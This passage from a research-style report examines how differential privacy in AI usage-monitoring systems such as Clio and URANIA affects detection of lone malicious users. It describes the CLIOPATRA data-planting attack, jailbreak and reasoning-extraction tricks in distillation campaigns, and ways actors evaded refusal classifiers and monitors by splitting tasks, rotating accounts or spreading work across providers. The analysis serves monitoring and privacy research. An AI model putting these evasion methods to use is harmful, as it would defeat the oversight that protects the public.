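At an ε as large as 17, URANIA still misses a fifth of the topics it covers without noise. The definition of DP doesn't explain this loss, since at that ε it would allow a reader to detect one conversation almost with certainty. URANIA's mechanism must therefore cause most of the loss, and a better one might avoid some of it.

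Liu and colleagues mainly blame the private clustering. With a smaller privacy budget, the algorithm produces fewer usable centres and places many of them far from the data. Some attract no conversations. When ε drops from 17 to 14, the number of clusters falls by 11 percent but topic coverage falls by 36 percent. The team suspects that the algorithm systematically excludes certain types of conversation, but can't tell from its evaluation which topics disappear. Small topics seem the most likely to, since a few conversations have little influence on where a noisy centre ends up, but nobody has confirmed this.

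Even the coverage figures are too optimistic for someone looking for a lone actor. The clusters in the simplified Clio contain about 150 conversations on average, so most topics in the comparison are fairly common. A use that appears in only one conversation would rarely count as a topic, so URANIA could miss every lone actor even if it covered every topic in the comparison.

The keyword list removes further detail. In one test conversation, a user asks whether the assistant speaks Russian. The simplified Clio files it under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and URANIA under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suggest that words such as "Russian" may be missing from the list.

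A word has to be common to get onto the keyword list. With ε = 1 and δ = 10^-8 for the whole selection, and up to five keywords per conversation, a word must appear in about 90 conversations to have a better-than-even chance of selection. A model then cuts several thousand such words down to about 200. Even if a rare dangerous use got its own cluster, URANIA would have to describe it in words that are common elsewhere. Having a model suggest the candidate keywords, instead of choosing them by word frequency, raised topic coverage at the "low" setting from 0.461 to 0.589.

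URANIA can also describe uses that don't exist. The added noise may make an empty cluster pass the size test. URANIA then gives the cluster random keywords, and the model uses them to describe a topic that perhaps nobody raised. A monitor who reads about a worrying new use therefore can't be sure that it happened.

URANIA may show some activity by a persistent actor that Clio would not, because URANIA counts conversations and has no minimum number of accounts. For example, 200 similar conversations from one account could form a cluster that passes URANIA's size test, while Clio would discard that cluster.

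### Quality scores that do not register lost topics

Liu and colleagues also had a language model choose which of two summaries, one from URANIA and one from the simplified Clio, better described a given conversation. It chose URANIA's summary 62 to 70 percent of the time across all the private settings. At the "high" setting, where topic coverage was below 8 percent, it still chose URANIA's 64 percent of the time.

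Another measure was equally misleading. For each URANIA summary, the researchers found the closest summary from the simplified Clio and measured how similar the two were in meaning. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average was 0.750 at the "very low" setting and 0.774 at the "high" setting. The setting that lost the most topics had the best score. This can happen because the average covers only the summaries URANIA produced, so a missing topic can't lower it.

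Liu and colleagues suggest that private summaries may seem more concise and focused to a model, and that human judges might notice the lost detail more readily. When a model scored the summaries separately from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4, so it preferred one poor description to another. A provider that relied on these scores could conclude that strong privacy barely reduces the quality of summaries. To find out what happened to rare uses, it would have to plant some in the data and count how many appear in the summaries.

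Liu and colleagues ran a small test of this kind to measure privacy. They created 100 conversations, one of them about a sensitive medical topic, and ran each system 200 times, leaving out the sensitive conversation in half of the runs. They used a simple detector to predict from the summaries whether the conversation had been included. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.53 for URANIA at ε = 21 and 0.58 for the simplified Clio.

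The researchers present the lower score as evidence of better privacy, but a monitor looking for one dangerous conversation has the same task as the detector. The detector did little better than guessing with either system. A stronger detector might do better, especially without DP, but the result suggests that summarising and clustering hide a single conversation quite well before any noise is added.

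### Why researchers still want a formal guarantee

The argument for using DP, even if Clio already hides rare users, is that a deliberate attack can defeat Clio's protection. Annamalai and colleagues developed one such attack, CLIOPATRA, in which an outsider plants conversations that lead Clio to reveal what another user has told the chatbot. One member of the team, Peter Kairouz, also worked on URANIA.

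The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They mixed 100 invented medical conversations with 1,000 real chats from a public collection. The attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to discover an illness in the target's medical history. Guesses based on those facts alone were right 22 percent of the time.

The results depended on which models ran the copy. With Alibaba's Qwen models, the attacker gave a confident answer for 65 of the 100 targets, and all but one of the answers were right. With Anthropic's Claude models, the attacker gave only 17 confident answers, all of them right. In a further experiment in which the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack succeeded on 163 clusters across four families of models. Clio's final privacy check flagged none of those clusters and gave more than half of them the top privacy score.

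The check had been 98 percent accurate in Anthropic's own tests, which used descriptions with invented private details added. Here it accepted combinations of an age, a gender and a medical condition because no single detail seemed to identify anyone.

URANIA resisted the attack much better. At ε = 25, between 15 and 51 percent of the attacker's confident answers were correct, depending on the models, compared with all of them against Clio in the same experiment. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a summary, so the attacker could no longer trust what the summary revealed. At ε = 50 the protection was weaker, and with Qwen models every confident answer was correct again.

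At an ε of 25, the formal guarantee is far too weak to mean much, so the protection in this experiment came from how the mechanism works in practice. Annamalai and colleagues therefore don't recommend values this large. They argue that a formal guarantee is more reliable than a series of informal protections, but acknowledge that URANIA loses a lot of useful detail.

Their case for DP is strongest when a system publishes detailed summaries and attackers can add data to it. It doesn't show that DP would preserve more information about rare uses. The random diseases that mislead the attacker would also mislead a monitor.

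### Anthropic's 2026 pilot

In August 2026 Anthropic described a pilot that gave outsiders more access to this kind of data. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers received only categories, descriptions and the share of conversations in each category, not the conversations themselves. Anthropic has published these results.

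The samples came from consumer accounts, not from companies or from developers who use Anthropic's models in their own software. The results therefore couldn't include dangerous use by either group, however common it was.

Anthropic shared most of the categories that described misuse, but removed or edited those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. The published data can therefore show an outside monitor what some people tried to do, but the monitor may miss a new method of evading the safeguards even after many people have adopted it. Neither DP nor aggregation causes this loss. Anthropic's safety team receives the aggregated data on misuse, so the company can still investigate. In each study, Anthropic's changes to the categories it reviewed, for this or any other reason, affected less than 5 percent of categories and conversations. That figure excludes one Oxford question,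 which Anthropic removed entirely because it suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading descriptions.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that cluster descriptions tend to "assume the worst", because the prompts encourage the model to name harmful behaviour clearly. A cluster's name may therefore sound more serious than its typical conversation. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters, and a small topic may share a cluster with unrelated behaviour. If a small, alarming cluster appears, that is a reason to look further, but weak evidence that anything has changed.

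#### The privacy audit

Before publishing the data, Anthropic gave it to privacy researchers at Imperial College London. They had two weeks to identify users or otherwise break the protections, with $1,000 of Claude credit and an offer of more. They couldn't identify anyone or find a violation of the privacy standard Anthropic had set.

The audit is good evidence that a determined reader can't easily identify people from these particular results. But the researchers worked from finished clusters, so they couldn't test what would happen if an attacker planted conversations beforehand. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider outside researchers, or people they know, who could learn about a study in advance and do this.

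Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It publishes the sampling period only after a study, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant the conversations or what question they had to fit. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling, land in the same cluster, and pass automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that privacy then depends on how hard it is to send many conversations, perhaps millions. They cite an Anthropic report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors already do so.

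Their results support part of Anthropic's case. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of targets exposed fell from 26 percent among 1,000 chats to 8 percent among 10,000 and 2 percent among 100,000. Sampling makes the attack even harder. If a provider samples one conversation in 400, an attacker needs to plant about 20,000 for 50 to be selected. The attacker can't improve the target's 1 in 400 chance of selection, so an attack on one particular conversation will nearly always fail. An attacker willing to expose any of thousands of people has a better chance.

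Anthropic has good reason to think a targeted attack on its research data is unlikely, but a small risk to each person can still be unacceptable when millions of people use the system. A formal guarantee would also still hold if Anthropic changed its sampling or gave researchers more access.

#### Larger minimum group sizes

The Imperial researchers unexpectedly found that when many unrelated people use the same software tool, a cluster description may repeat enough of the tool's wording to identify it. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a privacy violation, since the link revealed nothing about any identifiable person or organisation, but it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster and make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases.

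Both changes make sense for privacy, but they would also hide useful evidence. If a few dozen people shared a tool for attacking computer networks, an outside researcher might notice it from its wording. With a larger minimum, the researcher might see nothing until far more people were using the tool.

Suppose a dangerous method starts with one account and the number of users doubles every week. If the provider analyses every conversation and gives the method its own cluster, the method passes a minimum of 50 accounts in the seventh week and a minimum of 500 in the tenth. Raising the minimum tenfold delays this by about three weeks. If the provider samples only one conversation in 400 and each account has one relevant conversation a week, the method passes the two minimums in about the sixteenth and nineteenth weeks. A method that never spreads beyond 100 people would probably pass the lower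 minimum only if the provider analysed at least half of the conversations, and it would never pass the higher one.

### A hidden count that readers can work out

Minimum sizes sometimes fail to hide a rare case. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations that a model has sorted by user frustration. The published results show 70 percent as "low" and 29 percent as "medium", and leave out "high" because it has too few users. A reader can subtract these figures from the total and find that exactly one conversation was "high". Anthropic treats this as a privacy problem only if it leads to a more serious disclosure, such as a fact about an identifiable person.

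The same subtraction could help a monitor. Suppose the model had instead sorted the conversations by how much they would help someone build a weapon, and again one was "high". An outside reader could tell that the sample contained such a conversation, though not who wrote it, and could ask the provider to investigate. An exact count of 1 in a narrow cell would give the reader the same information.

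But in a cluster about domestic violence, the subtraction could help an abusive partner confirm a suspicion, and a provider can't hide the result from one reader without hiding it from the other. DP would hide it from both by adding noise. Even if the total of 100 stayed exact, at ε = 1 the noise in the two published counts would give the remainder a standard deviation of at least 2, too much to tell whether the true remainder is 0 or 1.

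Rounding already hides a single case in a large cluster. One conversation among 10,000 is 0.01 percent, which is too small to show when the provider publishes whole percentages. Readers can recover a single case mainly from small clusters, and many of these will no longer appear once Anthropic raises the minimums for publishing a cluster.

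## Which signs of AI risk remain visible

AI companies publish reports on people they catch misusing their models, and some give the number of accounts involved. A reader can compare those numbers with the detection limits of the reference setting. Under central DP, detection takes about eight accounts in a listed cell that is otherwise empty, or 20 that share a phrase nobody listed in advance. Under local DP, it takes about 12,000, even if the reader already knows what to look for.

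### How many accounts real cases involve

The most detailed source is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a single French-speaking activist used Claude in spring 2026 to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. The campaign lasted a month and used stolen API keys, the credentials that connect a customer's software to Claude. The activist rotated the keys so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

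As with other stolen credentials, an account-level table would count only the customers who owned the keys. If the provider classifies each customer by its most worrying type of request, keys from eight customers would probably trigger an alarm, but Anthropic doesn't say how many keys there were.

Anthropic attributes another operation to Russian espionage, consistent with public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and automated much of the work. Anthropic identifies one operator by an online alias but does not say how many accounts or people were involved.

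The biological cases are harder to judge. One researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a dangerous influenza virus. Another account relayed requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom drafted a grant application on pox viruses in about an hour. Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists intended harm, and the same research could help with vaccines or early warning. Still, a monitor would want to know about such work, which in the second case was a small part of the account's tens of thousands of messages.

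Distillation campaigns, which train one model on another's answers, are much larger. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of doing this covertly with Claude. It attributes the largest campaign to Alibaba, with more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak. Anthropic counted 5,380 accounts used by Moonshot and 273 by Zhipu. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that US security agencies made a similar accusation against Chinese AI companies in the same week.

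The table adds three smaller cases from Anthropic's report. The last column gives the chance of an alarm in one week under central DP, assuming all the dangerous accounts are active that week and fall into the same listed cell, which is otherwise empty.

| Case | Accounts or people | How Anthropic found it | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activist attacking political parties | one person, on stolen keys | not stated | depends on the number of keys |
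| Russian espionage | not stated | not stated | unknown |
| Influenza research | one person | not stated | 0.27% if one account |
| Alibaba's distillation campaign | over 3,500 accounts | irregular activity, traced to an organisation | practically 100% |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | one person, 29 accounts | internal investigation | practically 100% |
| Software for armed drones | small team, nine accounts, eight of them used only for ordinary work | internal investigation | 0.27% |
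| Political posts in Kenya | one person, one account | tip from OpenAI | 0.27% |

Local DP would hide even the distillation campaigns. In the reference setting, 3,500 accounts raise the probability of an alarm from 0.1 percent to only 2.6 percent, and 5,380 accounts raise it to 9 percent. Central DP would show either campaign in a narrow cell, but probably not in a programming cell with a million accounts, where ordinary weekly changes are larger. Alibaba's accounts were most unusual for their volume, about 850 exchanges each per day at the peak, but a table that counts each account once doesn't include that information.

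OpenAI's cases also show that a large operation can add very little to an AI provider's table. OpenAI banned one ChatGPT account belonging to a person linked to Chinese law enforcement. The influence operations behind it involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026), but those fake accounts were on other platforms. Many published counts are vaguer. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes one scam run from "a cluster" of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. OpenAI did not disclose the number of accounts in a later case involving Russian and Iranian operations, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

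All these cases are a selected sample, because reports can include only detected actors. Suppose a company catches 90 percent of large account networks but only 10 percent of lone actors. If it reports 50 of each, there were about 56 networks and 500 lone actors. Published cases can therefore show that lone actors exist and how few accounts they need, but not how common they are.

The selection probably also favours careless actors. Anthropic says that actors who openly state malicious intent are often less sophisticated, and that it chose its cases because they were notable and novel, not because they were typical. It also found a platform for life scientists that sent requests through a service that keeps no data, so even the provider could not see the content.

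### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators had found them. The sample has the same bias as the individual cases, and a second bias because the team kept only accounts with enough detail to classify. They sorted the observed behaviour using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact.

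The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues note that better detection may explain part of the rise. DP noise would hardly affect this result. If each half contained about 416 accounts and each account counted once, the noise would change the share by about a third of a percentage point.

Lateral movement, which means going from one compromised computer to others in the same network, was the study's strongest marker of a high-risk actor. DP could easily hide it because only 54 of the 832 accounts used the model for it. These accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

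Suppose Anthropic published one yearly table, at ε = 1, of how many banned accounts used each of ATT&CK's 14 tactics (broad stages of an attack). An account can appear in all 14 cells, so the sensitivity is 14 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 20. The most common tactic, evading defences, appears in about 700 accounts and would be obvious. Lateral movement would have to appear in 100 accounts for a reader to have an 80 percent chance of telling its cell from an empty one. With 54 accounts, the chance is about 5 percent.

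Anthropic could avoid this by counting each account only under the tactic most closely associated with high risk. The noise would then have a standard deviation of 1.4, and the 54 accounts would stand out in the yearly table. In a weekly table, the noise would still mostly hide them, since 54 accounts a year is about one a week.

Even an exact table of methods would miss the most dangerous actor that Guru and colleagues describe, the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built software around the model that let an AI agent carry out many stages of an attack by itself. ATT&CK has no category for that, so a table based on ATT&CK could not show it.

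### Signals that should survive

The table below applies the limits of the reference setting to seven signals. The contributor counts are rough estimates, except those taken from the cases above.

| Signal | Likely number of contributors | Visible in central DP | Visible in local DP | What else could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of refused dangerous requests | thousands a week | yes | only very large changes | changes to the filter, tasks split into harmless parts |
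| Jailbreak that has spread | dozens to thousands | yes, from about 20 | only from about 12,000 | users who reword it |
| Coordinated account network | 29 to 5,380 in the cases above | usually | no | accounts used in turn, innocent users with similar requests |
| Shift in agent autonomy or cyber use | tens of thousands or more | yes | yes, if large | no suitable category |
| One person's weapons project | 1 | no | no | similar legitimate research |
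| First use of a new method | 1 | no | no | no category exists yet |
| Small skilled team | 1 to 7 | no | no | work divided among accounts and sessions |

#### Refused requests

Suppose a provider's safety filter blocks dangerous requests from 2,000 accounts one week and 2,600 the next. Central DP would show the increase plainly. Under local DP, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of about 4,300, so the reader can't tell an increase from a decrease.

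The meaning of an increase in the refusal rate is less clear, because the rate depends on the filter as well as the users. Tamkin and colleagues compared the decisions of Anthropic's safety classifiers with a separate model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was. The two had a correlation of 0.71 across clusters of conversations. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. If a provider corrected errors like these, its refusal rate could change sharply even if its users behaved the same way as before.

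Attackers can also learn to avoid refusals. Anthropic reports that nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer were refused, but that its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into small pieces. If many people did this, the refusal rate would fall while misuse continued. A regulator can learn something from the rate only if the provider also says when it changed the filter, and even then a fall would not show that misuse had declined.

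#### Jailbreaks that spread

One real example of a widely shared phrase is the fixed instruction that Alibaba's campaign attached to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. More than 3,500 accounts used it, so the optimal rule for partition selection would be certain to publish it, provided that the system counts parts of messages as well as whole messages.

Another company's distillation campaign shows the stage before that. According to Anthropic, the company first sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the company then used the successful tricks in a larger attack. Even if every trick had come from a separate account, a private release would have at most about a 1 in 8,000 chance of showing any of the 12,000. A reader would probably see a successful trick only after the larger attack had begun.

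This delay may be tolerable for distillation, since the harm grows with the number of answers collected. But a trick for getting help with a weapon could cause harm while someone is still testing it.

#### Coordinated accounts

In Clio's best-known safety result, Tamkin and colleagues found a large cluster of conversations in which many automated accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff examined the accounts, concluded that they were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Clio also exposed a second network, whose accounts all used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play.

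A DP release could probably have shown both patterns if each network had a few dozen accounts (the only count in the paper is "many"). The shared prompt would be easier to show, because identical text doesn't have to be grouped by meaning. For the first pattern, a reader would see only that more accounts were asking for keywords on some topic, which could just as well be a new trend among marketers. Anthropic discovered the coordination by looking at individual accounts.

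Detection also depends on how quickly someone uses their accounts. The man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. If he used them all in one week, a weekly table would almost certainly reveal them, but if he used three a week, each table would have only a 2 percent chance of raising an alarm. A yearly count of distinct accounts would reveal all 29, as long as few innocent accounts fell into the same cell.

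#### Changes in autonomy and cyber use

Broad changes in how people use AI agents should remain visible under any sensible privacy system. If the number of accounts that let an agent work unattended for over an hour rises from 400,000 to 440,000, the increase is more than nine times the standard deviation of the noise, even under local DP. Local DP handles this signal better than any other in the table.

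A regulator could learn from such a figure that the means for automated attacks are spreading, but not who is attacking, because agentic tools are common among both attackers and ordinary programmers. Guru and colleagues found that 80 percent of the actors in their sample used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and that an actor's choice of interface had almost no relation to the actor's risk.

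### Signals that should disappear

The influenza researcher is close to the case that worries monitors most, in which one person works steadily on a dangerous subject for weeks. Even if nobody else were counted in the cell for that subject, a reader of seven weekly tables would have at most a 25 percent chance of detecting the researcher. In reality the cell would also include other influenza researchers, so even an exact count would not reveal this one.

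A single contributor can also be working on a very large project. Anthropic reports that one subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. The number of contributors would be the same if the subscriber had been building a website.

The first use of a new method is even harder to see, because there may be no cell for it and partition selection almost never publishes something that only one account has done. In 2026 Google announced that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit (a way to use a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its proactive search may have prevented this. Usage statistics would have helped little at that point, because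 nobody had a category for the exploit and the planned attacks had not started.

Small skilled teams are only slightly easier to detect than individuals. Three accounts in an otherwise empty cell set off the alarm 2 percent of the time, and few teams would put all their accounts in one cell. The Russian drone developers used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons split its work across sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose.

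AI makes this problem worse by letting small teams do more. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that targeted about 50 organisations and kept 13 AI agents collecting information on a schedule. If those agents ran from one account, they would add at most one to the table. As CyberScoop notes, investigators used to treat sophisticated attacks as a sign of a state with many staff, but that inference no longer works well. A small number of accounts was never good evidence of a small threat, and it is now even weaker evidence.

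### Do visible trends come before lone actors?

Someone who accepts all this could still argue that a regulator doesn't need to find each lone actor. On this view, lone actors usually copy their methods from others, so a regulator who watches the trends will be warned in time to strengthen the safeguards for everyone.

Some evidence supports this. In the espionage campaign of November 2025, AI agents carried out most of the attack. By September 2026, this method had spread to every class of actor that Anthropic investigated. The lone French-speaking activist used it that spring. By then, anyone who followed the subject knew that such attacks were possible, and some of the necessary software was public.

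General safeguards can also restrain people nobody has identified. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the influenza researcher to its weakest models, and the company thinks this greatly reduced the help the researcher could get. Guru and colleagues used their results to expand the classifiers for high-risk behaviour. If a trend in DP statistics led a provider to expand its classifiers too, the statistics would protect against lone actors without detecting any of them.

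But the same sequence of events also counts against the argument, because the first known user of the method was a single espionage group and the trend came afterwards. A regulator watching the trend would have had warning of the activist but not of the group, which had already broken into government targets in several countries. With a catastrophic attack, the first case may be the one a regulator needs to detect.

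The trend among the 832 accounts also depended on finding individuals. Anthropic detected and banned the accounts one by one and wrote a summary of each before counting them. DP could protect individuals' privacy when the trend is published, but it could not have produced the trend from ordinary usage data, in which most of these accounts would look like programmers' accounts. If detection of individuals gets worse, the trend becomes less reliable, and risk might even appear to fall because fewer dangerous accounts are found.

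For biology, there is no published trend to watch yet. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is a single count, and it covers institutions rather than individuals acting alone. Someone who prepares a biological attack by asking questions that thousands of students also ask may not follow any visible trend.

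A proper test would check whether a relevant statistic rose before known lone actors began, and count how often such a statistic rose without a lone actor following. Neither Anthropic's case reports nor the study of banned accounts does this, so the argument is plausible for copied cyber methods but mostly untested elsewhere.

### Do attackers leave enough traces?

The other reply is that a real project leaves far more than one trace. An attacker sends thousands of messages, opens accounts, rents servers and contacts victims, and a little noise seems unlikely to hide all of this.

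The published cases support the first half of this claim. Anthropic reports that Iranian propagandists who hid their location behind foreign phone numbers still told Claude where they worked and what their roles were. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports that revealed how their operation tried to stay hidden. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account whose email address had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. A French advertising company used a single Claude account to supply about 70 fake news sites, and gave itself away when the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other.

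Several of these traces were outside the AI provider's data. Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report, two came to light through tips, one from an investigative group and one from OpenAI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also draws on both Google's work for companies that have been attacked and activity in Gemini, its own AI model. Applying DP to usage statistics doesn't affect this outside evidence, which is a good reason not to rely on usage statistics alone.

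Inside a DP release, though, more traces from one account don't help, because account-level DP hides 1,000 suspicious messages as well as it hides one. Traces spread over several companies help only a little. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. Suppose a lone actor uses three AI providers in the same week, and each publishes a table at ε = 1. A reader who combines all three tables can detect the actor with a power of at most 2 percent, the same limit as for one table at ε = 3. Each provider's investigators can see only the part of the project carried out on their own platform.

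Some attackers break up their traces on purpose. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts* (2025), a Russian-speaking malware developer opened a new ChatGPT account for each conversation, made one small improvement to the software and then abandoned the account. This loses some of DP's protection because each account counts as a new contributor, and eight accounts in one revealing cell would probably set off an alarm. But a request to fix a small piece of code belongs in one of the table's busiest cells, where aggregation hides eight accounts as easily as one, so somebody has to connect the accounts to see the pattern.

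The argument from traces is also much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological ones. Each of the activist's 42 targets gave someone outside a chance to notice, and the stolen data appeared on a public leak site. A person preparing one biological attack may have no victims until it succeeds, so the early traces are mostly in conversations with the model and in any laboratory orders. In May 2026, a blocked request for help with a single grant application led Anthropic to the platform serving dozens of life scientists. Its investigators could follow that lead because they had the request itself, not just a noisy count that included it.

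## Privacy definitions that leave anomalous or targeted people unprotected

DP hides a lone actor because its inequality holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including the pair that differs only in the dangerous account. If a definition drops that pair, the limit on detection no longer applies to the account, and a release could reveal it while still protecting other people. Since 2015, several groups of computer scientists have proposed such definitions, which differ mainly in their rules for who loses protection.

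### Counting unusual people without changing the definition

Okada and colleagues designed a way to count outliers that satisfies ordinary differential privacy. They call a record an outlier if fewer than a set number of other records, say three, lie within a set distance of it. An AI provider could apply the same rule to accounts, measuring distance by how differently two accounts use the system.

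One person can change whether many other people count as outliers. Suppose records are points on a line, and a record is an outlier if it has fewer than three neighbours within a set distance. Anna is in the middle, three people share a spot at exactly that distance to her left, and three more share a spot at the same distance to her right. Each of the six has three neighbours (Anna and two companions), and Anna has six, so there are no outliers. If Anna moves far away, each of the six has only two neighbours and Anna has none, so the number of outliers jumps from 0 to 7.

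The noise has to cover this worst case, so the sensitivity is 7 on a line and 16 in a plane, compared with 1 for a count of accounts in a fixed cell. With a sensitivity of 16 and Laplace noise at ε = 1, there would have to be about 115 outliers for a reader to have an 80 percent chance of noticing that there were any. The sensitivity grows with the number of attributes. Clio turns each summary into 768 numbers, and with that many attributes the paper's lower bound on the sensitivity is 4,609.

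Real data rarely looks like the worst case, so Okada and colleagues also tried scaling the noise to how much one record could change the count in the actual dataset and in datasets close to it. The scale has to vary smoothly between similar datasets, or the amount of noise would itself reveal information about the data. In tests on two datasets of 50 records, each with five outliers, the standard method needed 10 to 30 times as much noise. With the new method, the noise had a standard deviation below 7 once ε reached 0.7.

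That is a large improvement, but the true count was only five. With a standard deviation of 7, a reader who accepts a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate would notice the five outliers less than 1 percent of the time. The algorithm is also slow, because its running time can double with each additional record it considers.

Okada and colleagues' other query reports which attributes contain the most outliers, so an analyst could learn how people are unusual. The researchers suggest that an ε between 0.8 and 1.6 might be acceptable for this query. Neither query can reveal a lone actor more reliably than the general limit allows.

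### Exempting the anomaly

Bittner and colleagues changed the definition instead. Under anomaly-restricted DP, two datasets are neighbours only if both contain the anomaly and they differ in one ordinary person. The DP inequality therefore protects ordinary people but doesn't apply to the anomaly. Bittner, Sarwate and Wright first outlined the idea in 2017 in *Differentially Private Noisy Search with Applications to Anomaly Detection (Abstract)*, using suspicious airport travellers and fraudulent card payments as examples. The US Department of Homeland Security and DARPA, the American military's research agency, helped fund the work.

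Their search method builds on group testing, which a statistician proposed during the Second World War as a cheap way to screen American draftees for syphilis by pooling their blood samples. Each person has an anomaly score, and the searcher can ask only about groups:

1. The searcher begins by treating everyone as equally likely to be the anomaly.
2. It splits the people at random into two groups, each with about half of the total probability.
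3. For each group, it receives the highest score with Laplace noise added.
4. It raises the probability of everyone in the group that seems to contain the anomaly, lowers the probability of everyone else, and splits them again.
5. It stops when one person's probability passes a set level, such as 50 percent, or when the privacy budget runs out.

Each round adds another ε to ordinary people's privacy loss. The number of rounds and the ε needed in each depend on how far the anomaly's score exceeds everyone else's. The noise is proportional to the highest score an ordinary person can have, because replacing one ordinary person can change a group's maximum by at most that much.

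Bittner and colleagues derive a bound on the average number of rounds for a simplified version. With 10 million accounts and enough noise to mislead the searcher in about 6 percent of rounds, the bound is roughly 40 to 50 rounds to become 95 percent sure of one account. If the dangerous account's score is 100 times the highest ordinary score, the total ε is about 1.3. At five times, it is about 32, and at 1.65 times it is well over 200, which is too high to protect anyone.

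The smallest of these gaps is the most realistic. Bittner and colleagues tested the method on a collection of Yahoo datasets with labelled anomalies, and the two they studied most closely had gaps of about 1.65-fold and 1.7-fold. They ran each setting 100 times and counted a search as successful if the anomaly was among the four most likely candidates. Errors fell steeply as the gap widened, and were very high when a tight privacy budget stopped the search early.

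The test conditions also favoured the method. The researchers reduced each dataset to a single anomaly and set the two thresholds from the true scores, whereas a real searcher would have to know both thresholds beforehand. In a search for a lone actor, there may be nobody to find in most weeks. The algorithm assumes that exactly one anomaly exists, so in those weeks it may flag an innocent account. Bittner and colleagues suggest handling several anomalies by dividing people into groups that probably contain one each, but that doesn't help when there are none.

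The method works without a trusted party only if it has a sensor that measures groups and never reads individuals. A chatbot provider can't be such a sensor. An outside regulator could still run the search by sending queries to the provider, but the provider would already know which account had the highest score.

### Protecting people who are nearly normal

Anomaly-restricted DP takes as given which person is anomalous. In practice, whether someone is anomalous depends on everyone else, and calling one person anomalous reveals that few others are like them. Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya proposed sensitive privacy to deal with this in *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies* (2019).

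Under their main rule, a record is an anomaly if at most β records, including itself, are similar to it. A record is sensitive if it is normal or if adding or removing up to k records could make it normal, so k sets a safety margin. The DP inequality must hold for every pair of datasets that differ by one sensitive record. With β = 10 and k = 3, a record is sensitive if at least eight records, including itself, are similar to it.

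*Identifying Anomalies while Preserving Privacy* (Asif, Vaidya and Papakonstantinou, 2021) gives a simple algorithm for the case where "similar" means identical, as with accounts in the same cell of a table. With the same settings, the provider adds Laplace noise to every count of 7 or more and publishes smaller counts exactly.

This is close to ideal for monitoring, and it reverses what usually happens to small counts. In the weekly table, the lone actor in an otherwise empty cell would appear as an exact 1, and only larger counts would still have noise.

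But a single account in the cell for questions about leaving a violent partner would also appear as an exact 1. Asif and colleagues acknowledge that anomalous records have no privacy in this version. If similar but not identical records also count, the simple algorithm generally fails, and they offer other constructions. Isolated people then usually keep a guarantee of the same form, but it is weaker the more isolated they are.

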